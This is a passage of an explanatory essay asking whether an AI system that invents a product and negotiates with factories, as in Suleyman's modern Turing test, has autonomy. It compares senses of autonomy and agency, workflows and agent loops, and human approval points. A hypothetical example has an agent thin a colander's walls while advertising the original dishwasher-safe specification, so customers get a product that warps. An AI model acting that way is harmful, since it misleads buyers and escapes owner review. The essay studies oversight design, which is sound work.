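# Can an AI that invents products and negotiates with manufacturers operate without autonomy?

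## The claim and the product chain it describes

To bring a new consumer product to market, someone has to study what people buy, think of a product, design it, look for a factory, bargain over the price, place an order and sell the goods. This sequence is the product chain. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help with each step, and since 2023 people in the AI industry have asked whether a single AI system could do nearly all of them.

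Whether such a system would be autonomous is a separate question. Autonomy has several senses, and the plainest is the extent to which a system operates without human involvement. One position is that a system running the product chain would have no autonomy, because a person could ask a chatbot for help with any job in the chain and a person chose the goal. The opposite position is that software that chooses a product and agrees on a price with a factory already makes decisions people used to make.

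Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, proposed the chain as a test for AI in 2023. He was then running the chatbot start-up Inflection AI and now leads Microsoft's AI division. Supporters of either position can cite parts of his remarks about the chain.

### The modern Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested judging machines by conversation. In his test, human judges exchange typed messages with a hidden partner and guess whether it is a person or a computer. By 2023 Suleyman thought that language models had passed this test or nearly passed it, and that passing was little evidence of what they could get done. He chose instead a test that required a model to act and measured its success by profit.

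In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (July 2023), Suleyman described what he called the modern Turing test. A person gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million within a few months by selling on an online retail platform. To succeed, the AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns.

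The steps vary slightly between accounts. In Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (June 2023), the AI devises an original product, writes an e-commerce business plan, finds manufacturers and lists the item for sale. Suleyman gave the fullest version that September, in a debate with the historian Yuval Noah Harari for The Economist (2023). In that version, the AI has three months to research the market, work out what consumers might like, generate images of the product and blueprints for making it, contact a manufacturer, negotiate the price, have the goods drop-shipped (sent straight from the supplier to the customer, so the seller holds no stock) and collect the revenue.

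Suleyman did not think that anyone could build this in 2023. In his essay, he considered some of the necessary technology already in place, including AutoGPT, a program that links tasks and has a language model carry them out, and LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. But systems could not yet reliably break a large goal into smaller ones and combine the results, and they lacked dependable memory and up-to-date databases of things like components. He guessed that success could be as little as two years away, and he wanted a public discussion, and probably a pause, before anyone deployed such a system.

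### What was left for people to do

The essay keeps people in the chain. Suleyman wrote that the AI would work with "minimal oversight", and that a human would still approve various points, open a bank account and sign the documents. But he added that "the work would all be done by an AI". He expected that once AIs could pass the test, a small team of managers could oversee "semi-autonomous AIs" running large parts of a business.

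Rob Wiblin pressed him on this in an interview released on 1 September 2023 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk. Wiblin saw a tension between Suleyman's statement that AI might run a profitable online business within two years and his statement that he did not expect to need a slowdown in AI development for perhaps ten. Suleyman answered that his forecast had always been that AI could plausibly pass the test "with minor human oversight". He said a person would have to register the company and manage the bank account, and some things "wouldn't be done completely autonomously". But he said the individual components "could be done autonomously", and gave the examples of inventing a product, writing the messages needed to get it made, negotiating the price and finding a drop shipper.

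Suleyman reserves for people the tasks of registering the company and looking after its account. These tasks give the venture an owner whom others can hold responsible, but neither involves choosing the product or deciding what to pay for it, which he leaves to the AI. The approvals in the July essay could matter more, since a person who must approve a product can also reject it. Suleyman does not say at which points approval would be needed, and how much control people keep depends largely on that.

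The book goes further than either. Bayesian Investor's *The Coming Wave* (2023), a review, quotes Suleyman's forecast that an AI would pass the test with a few minor human interventions within a year, and "probably fully autonomously within three to five years". Counting from publication, that puts full autonomy between 2026 and 2028. The review also notes that Suleyman recommends, in a single sentence, avoiding autonomy as part of keeping AI under control. He can predict a fully autonomous product business and warn against autonomy without contradiction, but doing both would be odd if he thought such a business involved no autonomy.

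### Harari's reply

The debate's moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Suleyman to describe the world of 2028. He explained his test and said it was quite likely that within five years an AI would do "the majority of that task autonomously". He said it would not complete the whole task, because many steps were tricky, but it would telephone people to negotiate and call on other AIs to get the sequence of a supply chain right.

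Harari said that as an outsider to the industry he could not judge how likely this was. Taking the forecast as given, he called it the end of human-dominated history, because Suleyman had just described a technology that can "make decisions independently" and come up with new ideas on its own. No earlier technology could do either. President Truman decided to drop the atom bomb on Hiroshima, and a printing press copies a poem that somebody wrote. On Harari's account, an AI that invents a product and then arranges to have it made has both produced the idea and acted on it.

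Harari answered as though Suleyman's claim covered the whole task, but Suleyman had said most of it. Harari's reply doesn't depend on the AI doing everything, though. If the AI picks the product and agrees the price, it has made two decisions in the ordinary sense of the word, even if a person opened the bank account.

A little later, while discussing the benefits of AI, Suleyman said that these systems are "not autonomous tools by default". He argued that capabilities do not simply emerge from the models; engineers try to build them in, and should choose and constrain them carefully. He also warned against reading intentions, agency or autonomy into the models as if they were people.

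I don't think Suleyman's second remark has to be a reversal of his forecast from the same conversation, on either man's terms. The remark is about what a model is like by default, before anyone has built a business system around it, while the forecast is about the finished system at work.

### Later versions

Suleyman has kept returning to the test. In March 2024 he told the World Economic Forum that it would show whether an AI could act like an entrepreneur by inventing a product, having it manufactured and selling it at a profit (Fell, *3 tech pioneers on the biggest AI breakthroughs*). This time he expected cheap and possibly open-source AI to do this within the next decade.

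In January 2026, Suleyman asked whether an AI agent could take $100,000 and "legally" turn it into $1 million, and called this the next big milestone he was watching for (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). So by his own account, the two-year forecast of mid-2023 had not yet come true. This short version of the claim adds the condition that the money be made legally and leaves out the product, the factory and the human approvals.

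People who repeated the test tended to drop the approvals too. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* summarised the original forecast as AI that creates and sells products autonomously within two years. In Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter by someone who had interviewed Suleyman, the owner does none of the work. Suleyman himself has been relaxed about the word "autonomous" elsewhere, though for a far smaller job than launching a product. When Bloomberg (2025) asked him in December whether people would be buying Christmas presents through an "autonomous AI agent" a year later, he said he was pretty certain that they would.

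### Models, tool calls, workflows and agents

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot email a factory or pay an invoice on its own. Developers get round this by having the model write requests, known as tool calls, in a fixed format that other software recognises. If the model needs the current price of silicone, for example, it writes a search request. A separate program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The same model can be part of very different systems, because what a system can affect depends on its tools. A search tool lets it read, an email tool lets it contact strangers, and a payment tool lets it spend money.

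In a workflow, code written in advance fixes the order of the steps. A programmer might specify that the system first collects customer reviews, then has a model summarise them, then has a model propose ten products. A model does the work at each stage but does not choose the next stage.

In an agent, the model chooses each action based on earlier results and continues until it judges the task done. The software around it runs a loop. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then makes a tool call. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats with the longer record. Suleyman described something similar in September 2023, according to TechSpot's *DeepMind co-founder predicts "third wave" of AI*. A user would give the AI a "general, high-level goal", and it would pursue that goal with whatever tools it had, talking to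 people and other AIs along the way.

Real products often mix the two designs. A fixed workflow can use an agent for one step, such as corresponding with factories.

### A kitchen product on a budget of $100,000

Take a small firm that has $100,000 and wants to sell a new kitchen product. The owner has registered the company and opened its bank account, and tells an AI system to develop a product and sell it at a profit. That is an assigned goal, an objective given by a person as opposed to one that the system sets for itself. The system then works through the chain:

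1. **Market research.** It reads customer reviews, compares the prices of existing products and looks for complaints that keep coming up. Many buyers, it turns out, have no room to store a colander.
2. **Product idea.** It draws up several candidates and settles on a colander that folds flat.
3. **Design.** It produces images, measurements and a specification of materials that a factory can work from.
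4. **Supplier search.** It finds factories that mould silicone, writes to them and compares their answers.
5. **Negotiation.** It bargains over price, quantity and delivery within a mandate, meaning the limits within which it may commit the firm. Here the mandate is at most $4 apiece for up to 10,000 colanders.
6. **Order.** It sends the purchase order and pays the deposit.
7. **Sale.** It lists the colander online, buys advertising, answers customers and adjusts the price.

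The owner may add approval points, where the system must stop until a person agrees. One could come after step 2, when the system has proposed the colander, and another before step 6, when money is about to leave the account.

Similar firms exist. Zhang (2026), the president of the wholesale marketplace Alibaba.com, describes Joshua Stancle, who runs a company in Los Angeles that sells a waterless oral-care film. He has no other staff and uses AI for sourcing, marketing, web development and customer support. Stancle said it felt as if there were ten of him, and Zhang remarks that someone then needs a way to check whether the AI is doing its work properly. Alibaba.com has a commercial interest in small firms that source their goods online, so the example isn't neutral, but it does show that one person can already run a product business with AI at several steps.

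Suppose every factory quotes $6 for the colander. A simple workflow sends the counter-offer that its programmer prepared and, if that fails, stops or reports an error. An agent might go back to step 3 and specify a thinner wall, return to step 4 and write to factories in another country, or drop the colander and pick a different product from its list. The agent chooses among these options itself. The seven steps, the budget and the owner's goal are the same in both systems.

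### The argument for no autonomy

Suleyman does not claim in any of these statements that the product chain as a whole involves no autonomy. His closest remarks are about other things. He told 80,000 Hours that Inflection was not working on autonomy, but he was describing his company's plans and its personal assistant. His remark about tools that are not autonomous by default referred to models. More recently, according to TRT Haber's *Microsoft*, a Turkish news report of September 2026, he wrote that AIs have no innate preferences or motives, and that people design them to follow instructions and reach goals that people set. Someone could build the strong claim from these remarks, but it would be unfair to attribute it to him.

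It deserves a test anyway, since it is a natural thing to think about a system whose every step looks so ordinary. Stated as an argument, it runs:

1. Each step of the product chain is an assisted task, one in which software helps and a person remains in charge.
2. A chain of assisted tasks is itself assisted.
3. A person sets the goal and approves the key points.
4. So the product chain involves no autonomy.

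The first premise fits an owner who asks a chatbot for ten product ideas and picks one. It fits less well when the system itself writes to the factory and makes offers. Suleyman would not accept the premise, since he said that the individual components could be done autonomously. He thought the chain as a whole fell short because a person still had to register the company and manage the account. The argument instead starts from a lack of autonomy in the parts and concludes that the whole lacks it too, a step that depends on the second premise.

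The third premise is closest to what Suleyman described, but whether it is true depends on the firm. An owner who gives the system a budget and never looks at it again satisfies only the first half. Even where both halves hold, they directly show that a person is involved, which is weaker than showing that the system has no autonomy, because a system that needs two approvals in three months operates without human involvement most of the time.

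A defender can answer that hours without supervision are the wrong measure of autonomy. If autonomy means setting one's own goals, a system with an assigned goal isn't autonomous, however long its owner leaves it alone. Suleyman relies on that meaning at one point in the 80,000 Hours interview, when he includes a system's ability to design its own goals in the autonomy that worries him. By that standard, the colander system lacks autonomy even if it abandons the colander, as long as it is still trying to make its owner a profit.

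## What autonomy and agency mean

"Autonomy" has at least five senses that matter here: operating without human involvement, choosing the steps towards a goal, choosing the goal itself, relying on what one has learned rather than on what a designer built in, and governing oneself by one's own reasons. Two people can therefore agree on everything the colander system does and still disagree about whether it is autonomous. One might say it isn't, because the owner gave it the goal, while the other says it is, because nobody was watching when it agreed a price with the factory.

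Four cases help separate these senses. A thermostat switches the heating on whenever the room falls below 19 degrees. A chess program picks its moves once somebody starts a game. A clerk in a company's purchasing department buys colanders under the same mandate as the small firm's AI system. The fourth case is that AI system itself, in its agent form.

### Working without people

In its plainest sense, autonomy depends on how little people are involved while a system runs. In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, a survey of early research on software agents, Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that the word generally means operating without direct intervention or guidance by people or anything else. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* uses the term "semi-autonomous" for an agent with a human in the loop, who may supply it with observations and carry out the task. An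 owner who inspects a sample from the factory and reports a defect to the AI would be supplying an observation.

Measured by how often people step in, the thermostat can score higher than the clerk. It runs all winter without anyone touching it, while the clerk may need a manager's signature on every order. The chess program also scores well, since nobody helps it choose a move. The colander system's score depends on how many approval points the owner adds. But the thermostat scores highly only because it has so little to do, and the measure doesn't account for how much there is to decide.

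Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use "autonomy" in a similar sense, to mean the extent to which developers design an AI agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI. Suppose the owner hands the whole venture to an AI assistant, which gives the colander system its task and approves each step. By this definition the colander system has little autonomy, because it keeps consulting its user, the assistant. Yet the two systems together operate without human involvement after the owner's first instruction.

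### Choosing the steps and choosing the goal

An order can set a goal and leave open how to reach it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) think AI agents are distinctive because they can work out and carry out a sequence of actions without step-by-step guidance. AI companies differ over which sense of autonomy they put first. Lassiter and Bent (2026) quote two companies' descriptions in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of definitions and tests. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which is mostly about working without people. Anthropic describes agents that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", which is about choosing the steps.

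The thermostat chooses no steps because it only follows one rule. The chess program chooses every move, but only from those the rules allow. The clerk decides which factories to call, how hard to haggle and when to walk away. The colander agent makes the same decisions as the clerk but has more freedom, because it can also redesign the product or give up on colanders when every factory quotes $6.

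Computer scientists in the 1990s already disagreed about whether an autonomous agent must choose its own goals. In a 1997 definition that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, Franklin and Graesser required an autonomous agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda". In 1999, Wooldridge required only autonomous action that meets the system's "design objectives". The colander system easily satisfies Wooldridge's definition but seems to fail Franklin and Graesser's, because the agenda belongs to the owner.

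None of the four chooses its own goal at work. A householder sets the thermostat, a programmer tells the chess program to win, and an employer tells the clerk to buy colanders. But the clerk also has plans of her own, and she can resign.

Steps and goals are hard to separate. The owner asked for a profitable product, so the colander is a means to the owner's goal. But once the system has chosen the colander, it becomes the goal of everything that follows. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a standard way of planning, with broad goals at the top, subgoals in the middle and particular actions at the bottom. "Find a factory that can mould silicone for under $4" is a subgoal, and the system set it without anyone asking for a silicone product.

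How much the system decides therefore depends on how the owner words the request. A request for a folding colander would have made the choice of product part of the assigned goal, but if the owner had said "do something worthwhile with $100,000", the system would have had to decide what was worthwhile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both generating new goals and interpreting underspecified objectives at the top level of goal complexity, probably because a system given a very vague goal has to supply most of its content.

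### Learning and built-in knowledge

The textbook tradition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig uses autonomy in a rather different sense. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, judge an agent's success by a set of criteria called a performance measure. In this tradition, autonomy concerns where the agent's competence comes from. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, describe a system as autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour.

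Autonomy in this sense has little to do with goals, because somebody else can set the performance measure. It also has little to do with supervision. An apprentice carpenter who learned everything by practice but asks permission before each cut is autonomous in this sense but not in the plain one.

The thermostat isn't autonomous in this sense, because its manufacturer built in its only rule. A chess program relies on its programmers' knowledge if they wrote down how much a bishop is worth, and on its own experience if it worked out its assessments by playing millions of games against itself. The clerk has learned most of what she knows about suppliers by dealing with them.

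The colander system is hard to classify. Its language model's knowledge of kitchens and contracts came from training on text other people had written, before the owner used the system. That knowledge could count as the system's own experience or as something the developer put there, and a definition written before such models existed doesn't settle which. The system's behavior during the product chain is easier to classify because it depends on information no designer had beforehand. Complaints about storage in customer reviews led it to choose a folding colander, and the $6 quotes affect what it does next.

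According to the UMBC notes, an autonomous agent can also always say "no". That doesn't follow from the rest of the definition, because a system could learn everything from experience and never refuse an instruction. The ability to refuse fits better with the sense of autonomy that philosophers discuss.

### Governing oneself

Philosophers have understood autonomy in several ways. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Isaiah Berlin, who distinguished negative freedom, the absence of certain external constraints, from positive freedom, which they describe as the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. They also cite Daniel Dennett, who connected autonomy to the range of actions open to an agent.

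Self-government by one's own reasons requires more than either. It is close to a view of agency that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call hierarchical and trace to Harry Frankfurt and Charles Taylor. On this view, an agent has desires and also has attitudes towards those desires, which it can act on. A dog eats because it is hungry, but a person can ask herself why she eats when she is stressed, decide that anxiety shouldn't drive her behaviour, and adopt a policy of eating differently.

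Unlike the thermostat and the chess program, the clerk has this capacity, even when she only follows orders. If she learns that the cheapest factory locks its fire exits, she can refuse to buy there, even though she is authorized to pay its price.

The colander system might turn the same factory down and could write a persuasive paragraph explaining why, but it is much harder to say whether the reasons would be its own. Its developer may have trained it to avoid such suppliers, but the clerk's parents trained her too, so training can't be the whole difference. On the hierarchical view, the question is whether the system can step back from its training and endorse or reject it. A well-written paragraph is weak evidence that it can, because the model learned to write by imitating people who can. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel deliberately avoid this problem by giving an account of AI agency that does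 not require humanlike mental states.

### Agency as a separate matter

Researchers often use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, but Feng and colleagues distinguish them. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. They accept that some people will deny that software has intentions, and they use "intention" loosely to mean whatever prompts an action. The actions an AI agent can carry out depend heavily on its tools, so its agency grows as developers add more tools.

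Feng and colleagues give two examples. One agent can call a calculator but cannot browse the web. It runs continuously in the background of an application and does large numbers of calculations without supervision. It has low agency because it can do so little, but it may still have high autonomy. The other agent has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback to make sure its next actions are good. It has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent.

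An owner can adjust agency and autonomy separately. Connecting the colander system to the firm's bank account raises its agency, because it can then pay a deposit. Making it ask before each payment lowers its autonomy but leaves it connected to the account. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. They illustrate this with one agent that keeps the same model and tools across five levels of autonomy, which differ in what the user does.

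The distinction limits what a "no autonomy" claim could establish, even if it were true. The owner's approval of every payment is evidence about who decides, but not about how much money the system can move. That amount matters a good deal if the owner gets into the habit of approving payments without reading them.

### Four profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead treat autonomy as one of four properties that together make up an AI system's agency, so a more autonomous system has more agency, other things being equal. They grade each property from 0 to 5.

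Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. One scale for measuring it is adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving vehicles. At level 0, a system can do only what its principal (the person or group that directs it) dictates. At level 3, it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input on critical decisions. At level 5, it does everything without oversight.

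Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and change it. A system's efficacy grade depends on how much it can change and on whether its environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", where the system affects the world only through people. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal directly, to breaking a goal into many subgoals and balancing them, to generating new goals. Generality is the range of tasks the system handles well.

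They then apply the scales to four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot from 2022; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that can use tools such as a web browser; and a Waymo self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
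| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude get the same grade for autonomy but differ on everything else. AlphaGo chooses its own moves, but people start and end the games and deal with technical faults, and it can affect only the game of Go. Claude can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, and some of these affect the outside world. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy of the four because it drives without human control, though it may request remote help in unusual situations. It is less general than either language model because it only drives.

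The claim that the product chain involves no autonomy assumes that help from a chatbot involves none. Yet Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, a 2 for autonomy because it composes its answers independently, even though people must start each task and check the results. That grade may be generous, since writing a reply on request takes little independence. It is also the judgement of two researchers, who acknowledge that the field still needs consistent ways to measure these properties. But level 0 is a strict standard, and a system that proposes a folding colander when asked to "suggest a kitchen product" has already done something its principal did not dictate.

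On these scales, the colander agent would score close to Claude with tools. Its autonomy would be about 3 if the owner makes the critical decisions, and perhaps 4 if the owner steps in only when something goes wrong. Its efficacy would be about 3, since it causes lasting changes but relies on factory workers and couriers to carry them out. It has many subgoals to balance, and it moves between research, design, bargaining and advertising.

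Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the ability to generate new goals as part of goal complexity rather than autonomy. A system could therefore reach full autonomy on their scale while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. None of the four systems reaches the level of goal complexity at which a system sets its own goals.

### Whether an agent must be autonomous

Lassiter and Bent describe a 2023 scale on which Morris and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for fully autonomous AI. The levels below it, in ascending order, are tool, consultant, collaborator and expert. Lassiter and Bent object that most of today's AI agents are not fully autonomous.

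In his doctoral thesis, *The Logical Modelling of Computational Multi-Agent Systems*, Michael Wooldridge (1992) noted that people often describe what agents do as autonomous and rational. He argued that these two properties are not enough to make something an agent, because a transistor, a very simple electronic switch, would then qualify. In a later survey, he and Jennings made the same point more mildly, calling autonomous rational action "a weak criterion for agenthood".

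Lassiter and Bent cite Wooldridge's thesis for the view that autonomous rational action is not a criterion for agenthood, but that is stronger than what he argued. He held that autonomy and rationality are not enough to make something an agent. They could still be necessary, so his transistor example leaves open whether an agent could lack autonomy. Other work allows for such agents more directly. The formal model in the thesis *Agents, Agency and Autonomy* has separate tiers for agents and autonomous agents, and the textbook term "semi-autonomous agent" would make no sense if every agent had to be fully autonomous.

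Wooldridge's own proposal borrows from Dennett, who coined the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Almost anything qualifies, even a light switch, since one can coherently say that it passes current because it believes we want it to. That description isn't useful, because a simpler mechanical explanation is available. Wooldridge therefore restricts the word "agent" to systems whose simplest consistent description involves beliefs and desires.

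The thermostat fails that test because no explanation of its behavior is shorter than "it switches on below 19 degrees." The colander system probably passes. The easiest way to predict that it will write to factories in another country after a round of $6 quotes is to say that it wants a lower price and thinks it might get one there. Wooldridge and Jennings regard such talk as a convenient tool for describing complex systems, so using it doesn't commit anyone to the view that the system really has desires. It also doesn't show how often the owner steps in, so one could consistently call the colander system an agent and deny that it is autonomous.

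### Where the product chain is autonomous

The results for the four cases are as follows.

| Sense of autonomy | Thermostat | Chess program | Purchasing clerk | Colander agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates without human involvement | Yes | Yes, after the start | Depends on the manager | Mostly, unless the owner adds many approval points |
| Chooses the steps | No | Yes, within the rules of chess | Yes | Yes |
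| Chooses the goal | No | No | Not at work | No, but it chooses subgoals |
| Relies on its own learning | No | Depends on the program | Yes | Partly |
| Governs itself by its own reasons | No | No | Yes | Doubtful |

An unqualified claim of "no autonomy" would require a "no" in every row of the last column. The claim is defensible about goals, because the owner decided that the firm should sell a kitchen product at a profit, and nothing in the example suggests that the system would start pursuing something else. It is also reasonable about self-government, but there it is equally true of the thermostat and the chess program, so it gives the owner no information specific to the product chain.

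The claim that the system operates without autonomy is hard to defend when it is about the steps. The system chose the colander over the other candidates, and it chose which factories to write to and what to offer them. These can still be real choices even though they followed from the model's training and the owner's instructions. A chess program's moves follow from its code and the position on the board, but it may beat the person who wrote it with a move that person did not choose and could not have found. Similarly, an owner who had never thought about colanders did not choose to sell one.

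The case that the AI chooses its own steps is weaker for a workflow, because the model makes choices only within each stage. It may still choose the product.

### Whether only self-chosen goals deserve the word

A defender can grant all of this and still insist that "autonomy" belongs only to those who set their own goals. This view has some merit. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and following someone else's instructions, however cleverly, is not making one's own law. It is also useful to have a word that separates software that serves its owner's aims from software that has acquired its own, because an owner would rightly worry more about the latter.

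But the restriction has odd results in other cases. A Waymo car would not be an autonomous vehicle, because a passenger tells it where to go. The clerk's job would involve no autonomy, because her employer tells her what to buy, even if she chose every supplier and settled every price without asking anyone. When employees say a job gives them autonomy, they usually mean they can decide how to do it. Suleyman uses the word this way too, calling an AI's work autonomous even when a person has set the goal.

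*Autonomy*, a paper on the theory of software agents, gives the word an absolute sense for theory and a weaker one for practical use. It advises against being dogmatic about the term in practice. On this view, what people call a program matters little as long as it is as robust and flexible as they need.

That advice suits an engineer better than it suits the owner of the firm. The owner can accept the defender's use of the word, but if "no autonomy" means only that the system did not choose its ultimate goal, the owner should not infer that a person picked the product, read the contract or compared the factory's price with others.

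## Whether a chain of simple steps can be autonomous

The second premise of the argument for no autonomy is that a chain of assisted tasks is itself assisted. It infers a property of the whole from a property of the parts, and such inferences are often mistaken, an error known as the fallacy of composition. If the first premise is true, software helps with each of the colander firm's seven steps and a person remains in charge. The second premise implies that the whole business is then assisted too, because it consists only of those steps.

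The fallacy of composition is the mistake of assuming that a whole has a property because all its parts have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of an investigative team whose members are all excellent researchers. The team may still be poor at investigating if its members can't work together. But the inference works for some properties. If every part of a chair is wooden, the chair is wooden. Whether a chain of assisted steps is itself assisted therefore depends on what kind of property "assisted" is.

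### Properties that pass from parts to wholes

The argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Grootendorst hold in *The fallacies of composition and division* that a property passes from parts to whole only if it is absolute and independent of structure. A property is absolute if one can check for it without comparing the thing to a standard. "Wooden" is absolute, but "light" is not, because a part and a machine count as light by different standards. A property is independent of structure if it doesn't matter how the parts fit together. A heap of green peas is green however one piles it, but shape depends on structure, since four triangles can form a larger triangle or a rectangle.

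"Assisted" seems to fail the second condition. An owner might supervise the market research on Monday and the design work on Tuesday, but the software might decide on Monday night which of ten ideas to design. The owner would then have supervised both steps without choosing the product. Similarly, whether a group can decide depends on how its members' decisions combine. In Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's example, every minister in a cabinet is resolute, but the cabinet is irresolute because the ministers want different things.

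A defender could reply that picking the idea on Monday night is also a step, so it should be assisted like the others. This reply preserves the second premise by making the first much harder to satisfy. If every choice between steps counts as a step, then "each step is assisted" means that a person is in charge of every choice in the business, which is what was in dispute.

None of this shows that the business is autonomous. A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion, and some chains of assisted tasks are assisted as a whole. Whether the business is autonomous depends on who connects the steps.

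### What a chain adds to its steps

That work includes at least four jobs. Somebody has to choose the next step. After the factories reply, the firm could make a counter-offer, order a sample or go back to the design, and the replies alone don't determine which. Somebody has to pass results from one step to the next, so that whoever bargains with the factory knows how thick the colander's walls should be. Somebody has to decide when a result is good enough, such as whether to accept a quote of $4 or search another week for a possible $3.50. And somebody has to work out what to do when a factory stops answering emails.

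A person who asks a chatbot for help with each task separately does all four jobs without noticing. Someone who hands the chain to a system also hands over some or all of these jobs. Researchers' definitions of autonomous agents reflect this. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires an autonomous agent to keep information from one interaction to the next, plan several steps ahead, use outside tools and act without a person approving each step. A single task could involve tools, but the other three conditions mostly concern what happens between tasks.

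Steps that seem safe individually may also combine in harmful ways, as Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. In the colander business, the system might make the walls thinner to lower the price, then write an advertisement from the original specification for a dishwasher-safe colander. Both tasks are ordinary, but together they could leave customers with a colander that warps in the dishwasher.

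Evidence about single steps can therefore be reassuring but incomplete. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' systems. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. But at that rate, a chain of 300 calls would contain two or three irreversible ones, and a chain from a business that spends its days writing to factories would probably contain many more. Anthropic acknowledges that because it examined the calls in isolation, it couldn't reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences.

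### The colander business as a workflow and as an agent

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes workflows, in which "predefined code paths" direct the work, from agents, in which the model directs it. The distinction is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, advises developers to start with a workflow and move to an agent only when a task needs one.

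Here is the colander business as a workflow, from market research to the deposit, with the owner passing the results along. Comments on the right name who makes each choice.

```
# PROGRAMMER: which lines there are, and their order

reviews   = collect_reviews("kitchen tools")       # OWNER: what market to study
ideas     = model("propose 10 products", reviews)  # MODEL: which ten
idea      = owner_picks(ideas)                     # OWNER: which one
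spec      = model("write specification", idea)     # MODEL: size, material, hinge
spec      = owner_corrects(spec)                   # OWNER: whether it is good enough
factories = search_directory(spec.material)
shortlist = model("choose the best 3", factories)  # MODEL: which three
factory   = owner_picks(shortlist)                 # OWNER: which one
offer     = model("draft an offer", factory, spec) # MODEL: opening price, wording
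owner_sends(offer)                                 # OWNER: whether to send it
quote     = owner_enters_reply()
if quote > 4.00: stop()                            # OWNER: the limit

# PROGRAMMER: to stop there
owner_pays_deposit(factory)                        # OWNER: whether to buy
```

The agent version is shorter, although it covers the sale as well.

```
tools   = [search, design, email, pay, sell]       # PROGRAMMER: what it can do at all
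history = [goal, mandate]                          # OWNER: the goal and the limits

repeat up to 500 times:                            # PROGRAMMER: the most steps allowed
    action = model(history, tools)                 # MODEL: what to do next, or to finish
    if action is "finish": stop()
    if action exceeds mandate: result = "refused"  # PROGRAMMER: to refuse, not ask
    else: result = run(action)
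    history = history + [action, result]
```

The model makes choices on four lines of the workflow and on only one line of the agent, but the workflow's lines run once each, while the agent's line can run 500 times. Counting comments would therefore give the wrong impression of the agent. The choice of product, the choice of factory and every counter-offer come from that one line, and the owner appears only once, at the top.

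The programmer Simon Willison calls this design "tools in a loop". In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he explains that the record of earlier steps serves as the model's short-term memory. In the colander agent, the last line of the loop adds to that record automatically, so no person has to read a result before the model uses it.

When the factory quotes $6, the workflow stops at its test. The agent might instead go back to the design and thin the walls, although its program contains no instruction to do so after a high quote. The programmer provided the design tool and the loop, but the idea of changing the design in response to the quote came from the model.

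This flexibility also lets mistakes carry over into later steps. Anthropic warns that an agent's errors can compound, and it recommends that agents check their progress against real results at every step. If the model reads a $3.60 quote as the full price when the quote excludes packaging, the wrong figure goes into the history, and the model may base both the retail price and the advertising budget on it. In the workflow, the owner types in the quote and has a chance to notice the mistake.

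### Designs in between

Many systems fall between these two, and in some systems called workflows the model chooses part of the route. In a design that Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a central model divides a job into subtasks and gives them to other models. The subtasks depend on the job, so the programmer doesn't know them in advance, yet Anthropic lists the design among workflows. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a workflow as a fixed graph, but the graph can contain loops, agents and "routers" that select the next branch. It can also contain checkpoints where the system waits for a person.

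*LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes a more deliberate division of control between the program and the model. In an open-ended task, the model decides what to do at each step, while the program limits the number of steps and checks whether to stop. The model can also choose which stage comes next, and the program then follows one of several prepared branches. A colander system built this way could decide for itself to return to the design after a $6 quote, but only if a programmer had prepared that branch.

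Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose building fully autonomous agents, rank designs like these on a five-level scale, by how much the model controls what the program does. The right-hand column below gives examples from the colander business.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | It writes a product description, and the program displays it |
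| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | It labels a factory's reply a quote or a question, and each label leads to different code |
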